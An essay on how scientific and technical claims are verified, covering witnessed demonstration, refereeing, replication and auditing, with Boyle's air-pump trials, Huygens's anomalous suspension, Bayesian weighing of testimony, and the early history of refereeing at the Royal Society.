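# Demonstration and Peer Review as Ways of Verifying Scientific and Technical Claims

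## Four ways to back a claim

Anyone who claims a scientific result or a working technical device has to give other people some reason to believe it. Since the seventeenth century, researchers have done this by showing the result or device to witnesses, sending written accounts to experts for judgement, repeating one another's work, and opening their equipment and records to outsiders. Philosophers use the word "warrant" for whatever entitles someone to believe a claim, and these practices supply warrant of different kinds and strengths. The Royal Society of London, founded in 1660, made witnessed experiments central to its early meetings. Scientific journals later came to depend on refereeing, in which an editor asks chosen experts to assess a paper before deciding whether to publish it. Only from about the 1970s was this practice called "peer review" and treated as a mark of scientific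 legitimacy. Companies that build AI systems now also make claims that outsiders would like to check, above all the claim that a system is safe.

### Checking an empty vessel

The differences are easier to see with a simple claim, such as that a pump has emptied a glass vessel of air. *Pump and Circumstance* (Shapin, 1984) describes the machine Robert Boyle used for this around 1660. A glass vessel of about 30 quarts sat on top of a brass cylinder with a wooden piston inside. The operator opened a stopcock between the two and drew the piston down, so that air from the vessel spread into the cylinder. He then closed the stopcock, opened a second valve, and pushed the air in the cylinder out into the room. After many strokes the piston became too hard to move, and the experimenters then considered the vessel empty. Air could leak back in where the glass met the cylinder, or around the piston.

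So the claim already contains a judgement, because people can't see an absence of air. They infer it from a stiff piston, or from the falling mercury of a barometer inside the vessel.

A witness who watches a demonstration in person can establish that something happened at that place and time, such as that the operator pumped and the mercury fell. She cannot see a slow leak or an error in the barometer's reading, and she doesn't know about any trials the operator ran before she arrived.

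A referee has only the written report. He can ask whether the method could have produced the readings, whether the writer dealt with leaks, and whether the conclusion goes further than the readings allow, but he cannot tell whether anyone ran the experiment. *Sceptic communities should question their own biases toward peer review*, a chemist's article in Chemistry World, fairly describes what scientists expect of a refereed paper: that the authors did the work as stated and that the conclusions are accurate. The referee has almost no means of testing whether they did the work. Referees also miss errors on the page. The chemist says it is not unusual to find proposed reaction mechanisms with clear faults in specialist journals, and has seen a catalytic cycle that left out the catalyst, though main conclusions are rarely debunked.

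A replicator builds or borrows another pump and repeats the experiment. If her mercury falls too, the effect does not depend on the first operator or his glass. But two pumps built to the same drawing may have the same defect. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, since either the original claim was wrong or her pump leaks.

An auditor inspects the apparatus and the records. He can test the seals, compare the barometer with a trusted one, and read the notebook, where he may find the eleven failed trials that the operator left out of the report. The other three methods don't give this access. But the auditor sees only what the owner lets him see, and even a sound pump and a tidy notebook are only indirect evidence that the vessel was empty on a given afternoon.

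Any of these people may be a friend, employee or rival of the person making the claim. Independent verification means a check of any kind by someone who neither made the claim nor gains from its acceptance.

### Two senses of "demonstration"

In ordinary use, a demonstration is the showing of an effect to observers as it happens. In an older, mathematical sense, it is a proof that anyone who follows it must accept. According to Shapin, scholars before about 1660 sharply separated knowledge from opinion, counted as knowledge only what was as certain as logic and geometry, and hoped to make physics equally certain. The English experimenters of the mid-seventeenth century gladly gave up this hope. They held that explanations in physics could only be probable, but that observed facts could have practical certainty, which they called "moral" certainty. They compared nature to a clock, because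 an observer can be sure what hour the hands show without being sure what wheels are turning behind the dial.

The pump offers an example of each sense. Showing the falling mercury to a roomful of people is a demonstration in the experimental sense. For the mathematical sense, let the vessel have volume V and the cylinder volume v, and suppose that nothing leaks. Each stroke spreads the remaining air over V + v and throws away the part in the cylinder, so a fraction V/(V + v) stays behind. After n strokes the fraction left is

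(V/(V + v))ⁿ

which is greater than zero for every n. With a cylinder one tenth the size of the vessel, about 6% of the air remains after thirty strokes. It follows that a pump of this kind never empties a vessel completely, and nobody needs to touch a pump to know it. "Empty" can only mean "below some stated level". The proof has a limit of its own, however. It holds for a pump without leaks and with fixed volumes, and no proof can establish that the brass and glass in the room match that description. Someone has to go and look.

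### Reproduction and replication

Some fields use "reproduce" and "replicate" as synonyms, while others use them in opposite senses. A committee of the US National Academies tried to clear up this confusion in *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). It defined reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and analysis, and replicability as getting consistent results across studies of the same question that each collect their own data.

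Suppose the operator writes down the height of the mercury after every stroke and calculates from this table how much air is left. A colleague who redoes the calculation from the same table is attempting a reproduction, while one who pumps out a vessel afresh and makes a new table is attempting a replication. A reproduction will expose an arithmetic error but not a sticking barometer or an invented table, because it starts from the same bad numbers.

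The committee distinguished reproducibility from replication by asking four questions about any result. Did the researchers present their data and analysis clearly enough for someone to check them? Do the data and analysis support the result? Does the result appear again in the setting of the original study? Does it appear in a wider range of settings? Reproducibility covers the first two questions. Replication begins when someone collects new data, and the committee calls results "generalizable" if they also hold in other contexts or populations.

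Readers of older papers should still check which usage the writers meant. The National Academies committee relied on a 2018 review by Lorena Barba, who found that some disciplines don't distinguish between the two terms, some use them as above, and some swap their meanings. In 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computer scientists, introduced badges for its papers with the meanings swapped. It used "replicability" for reusing the original author's digital materials and "reproducibility" for building new ones from scratch.

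The committee also notes that the original team can replicate its own study in its own laboratory, so a replication is not automatically an independent verification. Agreement among measurements shows precision, not accuracy. The readings of every pump-maker in Europe could agree closely and still be wrong if all their barometers came from one careless workshop.

### Once, never, and how often

How much any of these checks can establish depends on the form of the claim. "The pump emptied this vessel" is a claim that something exists or has happened at least once. "This seal never leaks" is a claim that something never happens. "The pump reaches the stated level in 95 attempts out of 100" is a claim about a rate.

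Showing an effect to witnesses is a good way to verify that it exists, because one successful trial is enough, however many failed before it. For a claim that a pump never leaks, a single leak in front of reliable observers would refute it, but an afternoon without a leak hardly supports it. A pump that fails in one run out of twenty has about a 36% chance of getting through twenty runs without a failure, and one that fails once in a hundred has about a 5% chance of getting through 300. These figures also assume that the runs are independent and resemble the conditions in which people will later use the pump, which is not the case when the demonstrator picks the day and the vessel.

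A claim that something will never happen is better supported by reasons why it cannot happen. A mathematical proof rules out every case at once, within its assumptions. An auditor who finds that the vessel is a single piece of glass with no joint has better grounds for saying it will not leak at the joint than any number of spectators.

Checking a claim about a rate requires a count of all attempts, including failures. A witness sees too few runs to help much. A replicator adds runs, and a referee can at least demand the total. An auditor who reads the operator's notebook can check the rate best, provided that the operator recorded every attempt.

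### Taking other people's word

Most people will never carry out any of these checks on most of what they believe. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) used himself as an example. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity physics is correct, but he had the evidence for neither. Given his struggles with freshman calculus, he doubted that he could ever acquire the evidence for relativity. Hardwig argued that a person B can still rationally believe a proposition if "B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe" it. B's reasons concern A, and in particular whether A has made the necessary inquiry. Hardwig thought these reasons were enough even if B could not understand A's evidence. Denying this, he argued, would lead to the paradox that the more a culture knows, the less rational its members become.

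Hardwig went further and argued that a layman who insists on judging everything for himself will have cruder and less reliable beliefs than one who defers. Laymen may question an expert's honesty or point out that the expert has an interest in the outcome. Hardwig observed that such objections matter more coming from outsiders than from colleagues, since colleagues can test the argument itself and will detect bias in it. This is a good reason to care about independence in verification, because an outsider who cannot assess a seal or a calculation can often still find out who paid for the inspection.

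Experts are in much the same position as laymen. Hardwig noted that scientists do not repeat each other's experiments unless the result is important and seems suspicious. His main example was a 1983 particle-physics paper with 99 authors, part of a series of experiments that cost perhaps $10 million. About 50 physicists spent about 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups in different regions then divided up the analysis, searching about 2.5 million pictures to isolate 47 events of interest. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig argued that either a person can know something without possessing the evidence for it, or the knower in such cases is the community rather than any single member.

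All of this fits poorly with the motto of the Royal Society, *nullius in verba*. The Society dates it to the First Charter of 1662, translates it as "take nobody's word for it", and explains it as a resolve to withstand authority and to verify statements by experiment. (Some popular histories translate it literally as "nothing in words", which Greg Dawes has shown to be a mistranslation.) The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson (2026), in *Nullius in verba*, remarks that the motto looks wildly hypocritical in a body that holds lectures and publishes journals. In the seventeenth century a Fellow could demonstrate a new telescope or prism at a meeting, but modern research depends on equipment that few people will ever see. The motto can also do harm when treated as a rule for individuals. Ellerton (2016), in *Whose word should you respect in any debate on science?*, describes how people who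 deny climate change use it to dismiss the testimony of climate scientists.

A more modest reading of the phrase survives Hardwig's argument. It comes from a line in which Horace declines to swear allegiance to the words of any master, which is a weaker refusal than declining to believe what one hears. On this reading, a claim must be open to checking by someone competent, whatever the rank of the person making it, but not everyone who believes the claim has to check it personally.

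### How far a report should move belief

If people have to rely on reports, they need some way to decide how much a report is worth. Probability theory supplies one. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The odds form of Bayes's rule, as Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Bayesian Updating*, set it out for students at MIT, is

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

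Prior and posterior odds are the odds that the claim is true before and after the report arrives. The Bayes factor is the probability of getting such a report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false.

Suppose someone puts the odds that the pump emptied the vessel at 1 to 100, then hears a report that is five times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The new odds are 5 to 100, which is a probability of 5/105, or about 4.8%. The report is evidence for the claim, but the claim is still very probably false. Orloff and Bloom give a similar medical example. A test detects 99% of people who have a disease and wrongly flags 2% of those who do not, and one person in 200 has the disease. A positive result multiplies the odds of having the disease by about 50, but a person who tests positive still has only about a one in five chance of having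 it.

How strongly a report supports a claim depends largely on how often the report would be made if the claim were false. If an observer says a vessel is empty whenever the piston gets stiff, whether or not there is a leak, his report multiplies the odds that it is empty by a factor close to 1, even if he is honest. A referee's approval is similarly weak evidence against fraud, because referees would approve a well-written fabrication about as often as a true account.

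Hardwig would have objected to calling B's reasons evidence. In his view, the case for a proposition gets no stronger when B merely learns that A has evidence for it. That seems right about the total evidence in the world, since B's learning adds none. But B's own odds for the claim should still rise if A would have been less likely to report it had it been false, and those are the odds B needs when deciding what to believe.

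His point matters again when there are several reports. Two reports with a factor of five each would take the odds from 1 in 100 to 25 in 100, a probability of 20%, and a third would take it to about 56%. Orloff and Bloom state that the factors can be multiplied this way only if the reports are conditionally independent, meaning that, whether the claim is true or false, one report doesn't make the other more or less likely. If the second person has only read the first person's letter, the second report has a factor of 1 and the probability stays at 4.8%. If both watched the same faulty barometer, the second report has a factor between 1 and 5. A single trial on a pump of different design, with a barometer from another workshop, may therefore change the odds more than a tenth witness in the same room.

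## Witnessed experiments at the early Royal Society, 1660–1700

In 1660 Boyle published *New Experiments Physico-Mechanical*, an account of forty-three trials with his air-pump. Hardly anyone owned such a machine, but he wanted people to believe his results. Over the next decade he and his colleagues at the Royal Society worked out how a result could count as established for people who had not witnessed the experiment. *Seeing and Believing*, the second chapter of Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer's *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985), is the best-known history of this effort.

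### The pump and its leaks

Robert Hooke, then Boyle's assistant, and the instrument maker Ralph Greatorex built Boyle's first air pump in 1658 and 1659. Otto von Guericke's earlier German pump had needed two strong men working for hours, and nobody could put apparatus inside it. Boyle's glass vessel, the "receiver", had a four-inch opening at the top for inserting apparatus. The operator turned a handle that moved the piston down and up by a toothed rack. At each stroke he also worked the stopcock by hand and pulled out a small valve to let the expelled air escape.

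Each stroke removed very little air because the cylinder, about 14 inches long and three inches across, held roughly a twentieth of the receiver's volume. Even without a leak, an operator would have needed about seventy strokes to reduce the air to a thirtieth of its original amount.

The pump leaked, so Boyle topped the piston with tanned shoe-leather and poured salad oil into the receiver and cylinder. He closed the upper opening with diachylon, a cement probably made by boiling vegetable oils with lead oxide, and fixed the stopcock with pitch, resin and wood ash. For small cracks in the glass, he recommended a stinking paste of quicklime, cheese scrapings and water, spread on linen.

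Boyle's seventeenth experiment, which Shapin and Schaffer think may have been the main reason for building the pump, suggests how much the leaks mattered. Boyle filled a three-foot glass tube with mercury and turned it upside down in a dish of mercury, where the column settled at about 29 inches. He thought the surrounding air was holding the column up by pressing on the mercury in the dish, and he expected the column to fall if he removed the air. He lowered the tube and dish into the receiver, cemented the joint where the tube stuck out at the top, and pumped. After a quarter of an hour the mercury stood about an inch above the dish and would fall no further, which Boyle blamed on air leaking in.

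That is plausible. An inch out of 29 means about 3.4% of the air remained. At that level, a stroke removes only about one six-hundredth of the air the receiver held at the start, so about three tablespoons of outside air leaking in per stroke would stop further progress.

Boyle used the same explanation for an outright failure. In his thirty-first experiment he pressed two polished marble discs together, wetted with alcohol to improve the contact, hung a four-ounce weight from the lower one, and put them in the receiver. He thought air pressure held them together and expected them to separate as he pumped. They did not, and he again blamed the remaining air. Calculation supports his explanation here too. The discs were 2⅓ inches across, so a thirtieth of normal air pressure would still push the lower one upwards with a force of about two pounds, several times the weight it had to hold. But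 a leak can excuse any failed result unless someone measures it separately, and Boyle's attempt to do so in the seventeenth experiment failed because the mercury sank below his paper scale.

Few people could check any of this on a pump of their own. Boyle gave his original machine to the Royal Society in May 1661 and had one or two redesigned pumps in Oxford. The Dutch mathematician and astronomer Christiaan Huygens had one in The Hague, and a private academy in Paris had one from 1663. There was probably one in Cambridge and perhaps one in Halifax, and the new Académie Royale des Sciences in Paris had its own by 1668. Pumps were expensive. Boyle, a son of the Earl of Cork, could afford one, but Huygens's elder brother dropped out of the brothers' joint project because he feared the cost. Pumps were also unreliable, and Shapin and Schaffer conclude that "every pump was always in trouble".

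### Turning a performance into a fact

Boyle hoped to establish "matters of fact", such as that the mercury fell when the operator pumped. Shapin and Schaffer argue that he did this with three "technologies": the air pump, rules for how experimenters should deal with one another, and a particular way of writing reports. The pump produced effects that nobody could see without it, and anyone who wanted to see them had to go where it stood and watch with others. The experimenters contrasted this shared viewing with the alchemist's work in a private closet.

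The social rules mostly governed disagreement. People could argue about causes, but were expected to do so modestly. Boyle told his nephew that he deliberately filled his essays with phrases like "perhaps" and "it is not improbable", though he spoke confidently about facts. He left a visible gap on the page between the account of an experiment and his thoughts on what it meant, so that a reader could accept one without the other. Even an alchemist could join the discussion if he presented a sound experiment and left out his theories.

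Philosophers had argued for centuries over whether a true vacuum can exist, and many expected Boyle's pump to settle the question. Boyle applied the rules here too, and declined to answer. By "vacuum" he meant a space with almost no air in it, and he left open whether some finer substance remained. He could think of no experiment that would decide this, so he treated it as a question for metaphysics.

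### Witnesses and the murder trial

The Society's staff carried the pump into its ordinary meeting rooms for trials, some of which were entertainments. The Danish ambassador saw the pump at work in February 1661, and the Duchess of Newcastle a similar display in 1667. When the Society was expecting the King in 1664, Christopher Wren, the future architect of St Paul's Cathedral, worried about finding an equally good experiment, one that would teach without being dull and surprise without looking like a juggler's trick.

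When Boyle needed readers to believe a result, he chose his witnesses more carefully and named them. For the seventeenth experiment he listed the mathematicians John Wallis and Seth Ward, along with Wren, and said he was glad of such "judicious and illustrious witnesses". He held that a witness must know what he is reporting and report it honestly. In practice people judged both partly by rank, and Shapin and Schaffer remark that Oxford professors were considered more reliable than Oxfordshire peasants. Hooke drew up a procedure for a certain number of those present to sign the Society's register of experiments as testimony.

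Boyle also argued for having several witnesses. He wrote that one person's testimony is not enough to convict a man of murder, but that the testimony of two witnesses of equal credit ordinarily is, because a "concurrence of such probabilities" may amount to moral certainty. Thomas Sprat, who published a history of the Society in 1667, wrote that courts decide matters of life and property on the word of two or three people, whereas the Society could offer sixty or a hundred.

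How much several witnesses strengthen a claim depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. If the odds that the receiver is nearly empty start at 1 to 100, and each witness's report is five times more likely when it is nearly empty than when it is not, three independent reports raise the probability to about 56%. If one hidden leak would fool all three witnesses in the same way, their reports count as only one, and the probability rises to about 4.8%.

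Sprat's hundred witnesses would not necessarily do much better. Suppose that when the receiver is still full of air, there is a one in fifty chance that a shared fault makes the trial look successful to everyone in the room. A unanimous report is then at most fifty times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. If the odds that the claim is true start at 1 to 100, the report can raise its probability to no more than one third, however many people sign the register.

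Boyle's argument is much stronger when the claim is only that the mercury fell. A witness could be wrong about that through inattention, bad eyesight or dishonesty, but one person's bad eyesight doesn't affect his neighbour's. Boyle therefore had good reason for his rule of being confident only about what people had seen, though he didn't always follow it. He explained what the witnesses saw by the "spring" of the air, its tendency to expand and push back when compressed. Shapin and Schaffer show that by the early 1660s he was treating the spring itself as a matter of fact, without explaining why it counted as one.

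### Readers as witnesses

Most people who heard about the pump would never see it. Boyle wrote *New Experiments* as a letter to his nephew, Lord Dungarvan, and said he wanted Dungarvan to be able to repeat the trials with as little trouble as possible. But he also wanted to satisfy readers who would not repeat them. Shapin coined the term "virtual witnessing" for this second aim, which was to describe an experiment in such detail that readers could picture it and would feel no need to see or repeat it themselves.

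Boyle admitted that his writing was long-winded. He defended his overlong sentences by saying that he would rather break the rules of rhetoric than leave out a useful detail. He also paid for expensive, detailed engravings and took care over them. They showed a particular pump, with shading and cut-away parts, and in one case a mouse lying dead in the receiver.

Boyle also reported failures, such as the marbles that would not separate. He thought this would reassure beginners whose own trials went wrong and show readers that he was not hiding inconvenient results. The second reason is fair, since someone inventing results has less cause to invent failures. Still, readers see only the failures a writer chooses to include. Shapin and Schaffer point out that no report can list every circumstance that might affect an experiment.

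Shapin and Schaffer call virtual witnessing the most powerful of Boyle's methods because it could multiply witnesses without limit. Written reports could certainly convince more people, and the journal that the Society's secretary, Henry Oldenburg, started in 1665 gave such reports a regular outlet. But readers of the same report all rely on the same testimony, so they are not separate witnesses in the sense that Boyle's comparison with a murder trial requires.

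Repeating Boyle's experiments on another pump would have provided stronger evidence than witnesses' testimony, but this rarely happened. In a sequel published in 1669, he admitted that in five or six years he had heard of only "one or two engines" that their owners had got to work, and of one or two new experiments made with them. By the mid-1670s he was recording small details because he thought that probably nobody, himself included, would ever repeat many of the trials. His long written descriptions were not enough to build a pump from. Shapin and Schaffer found nobody who made a version of Boyle's pump without first seeing one work.

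### The water that would not fall

Huygens attended air-pump trials in London in April 1661, and by the end of November he had a pump at home that he considered better than Boyle's. A bladder stayed inflated in its receiver all night, which Boyle had not managed, and Huygens claimed he could remove 99% of the air.

To test this, he repeated Boyle's nineteenth experiment, which used a tube of water instead of mercury. After five or six strokes the water fell to the level of the basin, as expected. But when he let the air back in, a bubble about the size of a hemp seed remained at the top of the tube, and he wondered where it had come from. He therefore left some water in the evacuated receiver for many hours, until no more bubbles came out, and in December 1661 he repeated the experiment with this purged water. The water now stayed at the top of the tube however long he pumped. When he let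 in a small bubble of air, the column came down.

This "anomalous suspension" was awkward for Boyle, who held that air pressure kept such columns up. Huygens concluded that his pump was excellent, and that ordinary water contains an unknown fluid, springier than common air, which pushes the column down. By February 1662 he was treating suspension of the column as the mark of a good pump. He asked his brother in Paris to have the philosopher Jacques Rohault build a pump and test it this way.

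Boyle concluded instead that if the water stayed up, there was still air in the receiver and Huygens's pump was a poor one. He recommended putting a gauge inside, either a small bladder that would swell as the air thinned or a bent tube with a bubble trapped in water. Huygens answered that he had done the experiment more than thirty times and had used bladders. Hooke said that he and Boyle questioned only the "stanchness" of Huygens's pump, not his reasoning. Each side used the result to judge whether the pump was good, and the quality of the pump to judge whether the result was right. The sociologist Harry Collins later named this circularity the experimenter's regress.

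At first, nobody in London could make the water stay suspended. In March 1662 Robert Moray, who handled the Society's correspondence with Huygens, admitted that the Society's pump was in worse order than the Dutch one and had done nothing worthwhile. Hooke took charge of the Society's experiments that November and tried repeatedly from December, but the pump was not airtight enough. Huygens came to London in the summer of 1663, and he and Hooke got the water to stay up using the rebuilt pump. *An experiment of Christian Huygens 'touching the Suspension of Water'*, a one-page manuscript in the Society's archives, records the trial under the date 8 July 1663. Huygens later wrote that the experiment had succeeded two or three times with a seven-foot tube, in front of Boyle, the Society's president Lord Brouncker, and many others.

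The witnesses established that the water stayed up but could not say why. Boyle observed that the experimenters had again used no gauge, so enough air might have remained to support three or four feet of water. A Latin letter printed in Huygens's *Oeuvres complètes. Tome IV. Correspondance 1662-1663* suggests getting round this problem by using mercury. The atmosphere can hold up only about 30 inches of mercury, so if a much taller column stayed up, something other than outside air must be helping. Boyle and Brouncker then reported that carefully purged mercury could stand at 52 inches without a pump.

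The physicist Michael Nauenberg, in *Solution to the Long Standing Puzzle of Huygens' "Anomalous Suspension"*, repeated the water experiments with a modern pump. With tap water, bubbles rose to the top of the tube and the column began to fall while the pressure in the receiver was still more than ten times what was needed to support it. After he purged some of the gas, the column stayed up until the pressure was much lower. When he put a tube of tap water and a tube of boiled water under the same glass, only the tap water dropped. Boyle and Huygens had therefore both reported accurately what they saw, but they had used different water. Huygens was right that something in ordinary water pushes the column down, but it is dissolved gas, not a new fluid. The people who watched Boyle's water fall were partly mistaken about what they had seen, because dissolved gas was helping to push the water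 down.

Nauenberg thinks that Huygens's purged water stayed up because the pump left too much air behind, as Boyle had suspected. A four-foot column would need at least 12% of normal air pressure to support it. Boyle's own first pump had apparently got down to about 3.4%, so this explanation is hard to accept unless Huygens's pump was a good deal worse. Leftover air also can't explain a 52-inch column of mercury in an open room. *Early observations of negative pressures in liquids*, an article in the American Journal of Physics, credits Huygens with discovering that a liquid under tension can stay intact at pressures where it would normally turn to vapour. Both leftover air and tension may have played a part in London, and the mercury trial is good evidence for tension.

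### Hobbes's objections

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes attacked the whole enterprise in his *Dialogus physicus* of August 1661. He thought that the receiver was always full. Air would get in between the piston and the cylinder wall and between the leather and the brass, and the cylinder would change shape under the strain. Boyle replied that his new pump stood under water, which would keep out common air, and he wanted an experiment to show that there was any finer substance that could pass through anything. Shapin and Schaffer think it very likely that Hobbes's attack prompted the redesign, because the changes dealt with exactly the leaks he had described. As late as July 1662 the Society was sending its pump away to have the piston and the top of the cylinder made to meet properly. Hobbes was right that the pump leaked but wrong that it removed nothing, because the mercury did fall.

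Hobbes also denied that the Society's rooms were a public place. The experimenters decided who could take part, and they never let him. He did not think that adding witnesses could produce certainty either. The historian J. L. Heilbron (1989), in his review *Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer, Leviathan and the air-pump*, quotes Hobbes's remark that "no infinite number of grave and learned men" could do so. Boyle answered that Hobbes had contributed no new experiment and, as far as he could remember, had not denied any of the facts in the book. This defended the facts well but did not answer the complaint about access. Only a handful of people in Europe could be critics if a critic had to bring his own experiment and the experiment needed a pump.

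Hobbes disagreed with Boyle most deeply about what counts as knowledge. He took geometry as his model and held that philosophy must show how effects follow from their causes, which accumulating experiments did not do. If one could work out a cause from its effects, he thought, a single experiment ought to be enough. Boyle had declined in *New Experiments* to say what made the air springy, on the ground that it was not his business. The particles of air might be like wool or tiny coiled springs, or they might whirl about as Descartes supposed, but Boyle meant only to show that air has a spring and to describe its effects. The results justified this approach. In 1662, in his answer to Hobbes and another critic, the Jesuit Franciscus Linus, he published the measurements behind what is now Boyle's law, which states that halving the volume of a quantity of air at constant temperature doubles its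 pressure. Anyone with a bent glass tube and some mercury could test the law without taking a view on what caused the spring.

*Leviathan and the Air-Pump* concludes that "it is ourselves and not reality that is responsible for what we know", and that Hobbes was right. Nauenberg objects that Boyle and Huygens got different results because they did different experiments, and his side-by-side tubes support him on that point. The book's case is stronger for the eighteen months when nobody in England could repeat Huygens's result and the argument depended on whose pump and whose skill people trusted.

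They also connect Boyle's rules with English politics after the civil war, when a community that could agree on facts while disagreeing peacefully about causes had obvious appeal. Heilbron praises their work on the difficulty of copying the pump, but complains that they left out the rest of Europe. Trials before trustworthy observers were common at the Accademia del Cimento in Florence, at the Jesuit scholar Athanasius Kircher's museum in Rome, and in the groups that preceded the Paris Academy of Sciences. The Florentines also discouraged speculation about causes. English politics may still explain why Boyle defended these practices as he did, but it can hardly explain why anyone adopted them. The Florentine academy had a full description of Boyle's pump but never built one, and a lack of witnesses cannot be the reason, since its members were used to performing experiments before observers.

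## How refereeing arose and became a mark of legitimacy, 1752–1989

Historians who have worked through the Royal Society's archives reject the usual story that Henry Oldenburg invented peer review. In that story, set in the same place and decade as the witnessed experiments, Oldenburg started the *Philosophical Transactions* in 1665, saw that he needed experts to tell him which papers to print, and so created the system that journals have used ever since. American Scientist's *After Peer Review* (2025) gives a related version, in which peer review grew out of public demonstrations. The historians' findings also count against the idea that referees took over from witnesses.

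### The Oldenburg story

According to the historian Baldwin (2020), in *Peer Review*, the belief that peer review dates from 1665 goes back to a 1971 article by the sociologists Harriet Zuckerman and Robert Merton. They mainly studied how referees at the American journal *Physical Review* made decisions, but they included some history, and Baldwin says they misunderstood or misdated some of Oldenburg's letters. Moxham and Fyfe (2017), in *The Royal Society and the prehistory of peer review, 1665-1965*, point out that Zuckerman and Merton did say the referee system had evolved. But the article jumped from the seventeenth century to the twentieth, and later writers cited it as proof of the 1665 date.

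Oldenburg ran the *Transactions* as a private business. He could rarely choose among submissions because he struggled to find enough to print. He took material from his letters, from the Society's meetings and from new books, and translated much of it himself. He may occasionally have asked a friend's opinion. He controlled the contents so tightly that people sometimes called him the journal's "author".

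The Society's power to license books is a better candidate for early peer review, and the historian Mario Biagioli has argued for it. Two members of the Council were supposed to read a work before the Council approved it. Between 1665 and 1708 the Society licensed every issue of the *Transactions* and about fifty books. But licensing was part of the state's system for suppressing sedition and heresy, and Moxham and Fyfe found that the reading was usually casual. They know of only one refusal, of a 1679 treatise on bees that drew royalist morals from mistaken natural history. With Robert Hooke's *Micrographia*, the Council cared much more about what the Society's name appeared on than about whether Hooke was right. When he would not cut the more speculative parts, the Council made him print a statement that the Society was not responsible for them.

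At the meetings, Fellows watched experiments and argued about them. Fyfe (2015), in *Peer review*, accepts that this was scrutiny by well-informed people, but says it was peer review only in the sense that a modern conference talk is peer-reviewed. Oldenburg might find something to publish at a meeting, as an editor might today. Witnessing and editing were separate activities that coexisted from 1665, so it is hard to see one as an early form of the other.

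### A committee that would not answer for the facts

After Oldenburg died in 1677, the Society's secretaries edited the *Transactions* for 75 years, still in a private capacity. Few readers realised this, so they blamed the Society for whatever appeared. John Hill, a botanist, actor and apothecary who had failed to become a Fellow, exploited this confusion in *A Review of the Works of the Royal Society* (1751), which attacked weak papers going back to 1665. One of his favourites was a 1703 report from Ceylon on catching waterfowl, in which the hunter wades in up to his neck with a clay pot over his head and pulls the birds under by their feet. Hill mocked the report by suggesting a series of improvements in a serious tone.

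The editor, Cromwell Mortimer, died suddenly soon afterwards, and the president had long been unfit, so the Council could change the system without humiliating anyone. In January 1752 it took over the journal and its costs, and its members also sat as a Committee of Papers. A Fellow had to "communicate" each paper to the Society, in effect vouching for it, and someone then read it at a meeting. The Committee met about every six weeks, worked from abstracts, and voted on each paper by secret ballot. The rules forbade discussion, to stop forceful members from swaying the rest. Around 1800 the Society was printing about 65% of the papers read to it.

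This procedure protected the Society well, because a secret ballot gave future critics like John Hill no particular person to attack. But it would be a poor way to find out whether an experiment had worked, because the voters had only a summary and could not discuss it with each other.

The Committee was open about how little its approval meant. From 1752 until 1957, a notice at the front of every part of the *Transactions* stated that the Committee chose papers for the importance or singularity of their subjects, or for the way the authors had treated them. The Society did not answer for "the certainty of the facts" or the soundness of the reasoning, which rested on the authors' credit. Moxham and Fyfe think the notice kept the Society's reputation from depending on any one claim and made it harder for promoters to use the Society's name to sell things.

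The Crown appointed and paid the members of the Académie Royale des Sciences in Paris, and part of their work was to judge inventions and discoveries by outsiders. Small committees investigated and reported in writing, and a favorable report could help an inventor get a patent or customers. According to Fyfe, in the late eighteenth century these committees tried to replicate and test the findings, which might take a long series of experiments. By the 1830s the Académie had stopped doing this because it took too much time. When it founded a journal, the *Comptes rendus*, in 1835, it chose not to require reports on papers so that it could publish quickly.

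The comparison with Paris is some of the best evidence on whether reading a paper is enough to verify its claims. The Paris academy was prepared to vouch for the facts in a paper, but it did not think reading was enough, so it sent members back to the apparatus to check them. The London committee read abstracts and did not vouch for the facts.

### From public reports to confidential ones

In 1830 two Fellows, the mathematician Charles Babbage and the physician Augustus Granville, attacked the Society in print. Granville, writing anonymously in *Science without a Head*, argued that research had become too specialised for the Committee of Papers. It had at most twenty-one members, many of whom stayed away, and they could not know every subject from anatomy to astronomy. Fyfe (2020) quotes the complaint that some of them had "not the smallest pretension to any knowledge whatever" of what they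 were voting on. Granville also noted that relying on individual experts' opinions might be "vastly objectionable".

The Committee could already consult a Fellow who knew the subject. The minutes record only five such referrals between 1780 and 1815, but Granville, who had gone through the minutes, wrote as if every paper was referred, so Fellows may have given much advice that went unrecorded. Other societies had similar practices. In 1731 the Edinburgh Medical Society told readers that it sent papers to the members who knew most about the subject, without telling the author who those members were. Baldwin quotes this notice, although it seems to conflict with her statement that nobody expected anonymity in these early systems. Refereeing therefore has no clear date of invention, but the Royal Society made it regular and put it in writing in the 1830s.

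Refereeing at the Royal Society began with a proposal for public rather than confidential reports. In 1831 William Whewell, a Cambridge polymath who had read French essays on recent papers, suggested that two Fellows write and sign a joint report on each paper sent to the *Transactions*. The Society would publish the reports in its new periodical, the *Proceedings*. Whewell hoped they would start discussions and help fill the periodical. He and the mathematician John Lubbock reviewed the first paper, but they disagreed fiercely about its claims and struggled to draft a report that both would sign.

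The Royal Society kept to its plan of publishing joint referee reports for a while. In November 1832 its president, the Duke of Sussex, announced that no paper would enter the *Transactions* without a written report. He admired the French reports, in which veterans with a European reputation could establish a discovery's importance at once. But referees were too polite to publish anything except strong praise, and writing a joint report on a mediocre paper wasted everyone's time. Within a year the Society had switched to having referees report separately and in confidence.

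Because the reports were confidential, readers saw neither the referees' names nor their reasons. They could tell only that the Society had decided to print the paper, and the notice at the front warned them not to read too much into that. A signed public report would have had something in common with the signed entries in the Society's old register of experiments.

For some years nobody was sure what a report should contain. Some were one sentence long and others ran to twenty closely written pages. In 1833 a referee sent in a letter full of criticisms of a paper by David Brewster on the structure of the eye, then left his fellow referee to write whatever report he thought best. The Society published the paper. By mid-century, two Fellows usually read each paper for the *Transactions*, one after the other because there was only one manuscript. George Gabriel Stokes, the physicist who was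 secretary from 1854 to 1885, passed on useful comments to the authors, many of them about flabby introductions and speculative conclusions. Referees also checked papers as far as they could by reading them. According to the University of St Andrews' *What was the function of early peer review?*, they pointed out flaws in logic, errors of fact and missing credit to earlier work.

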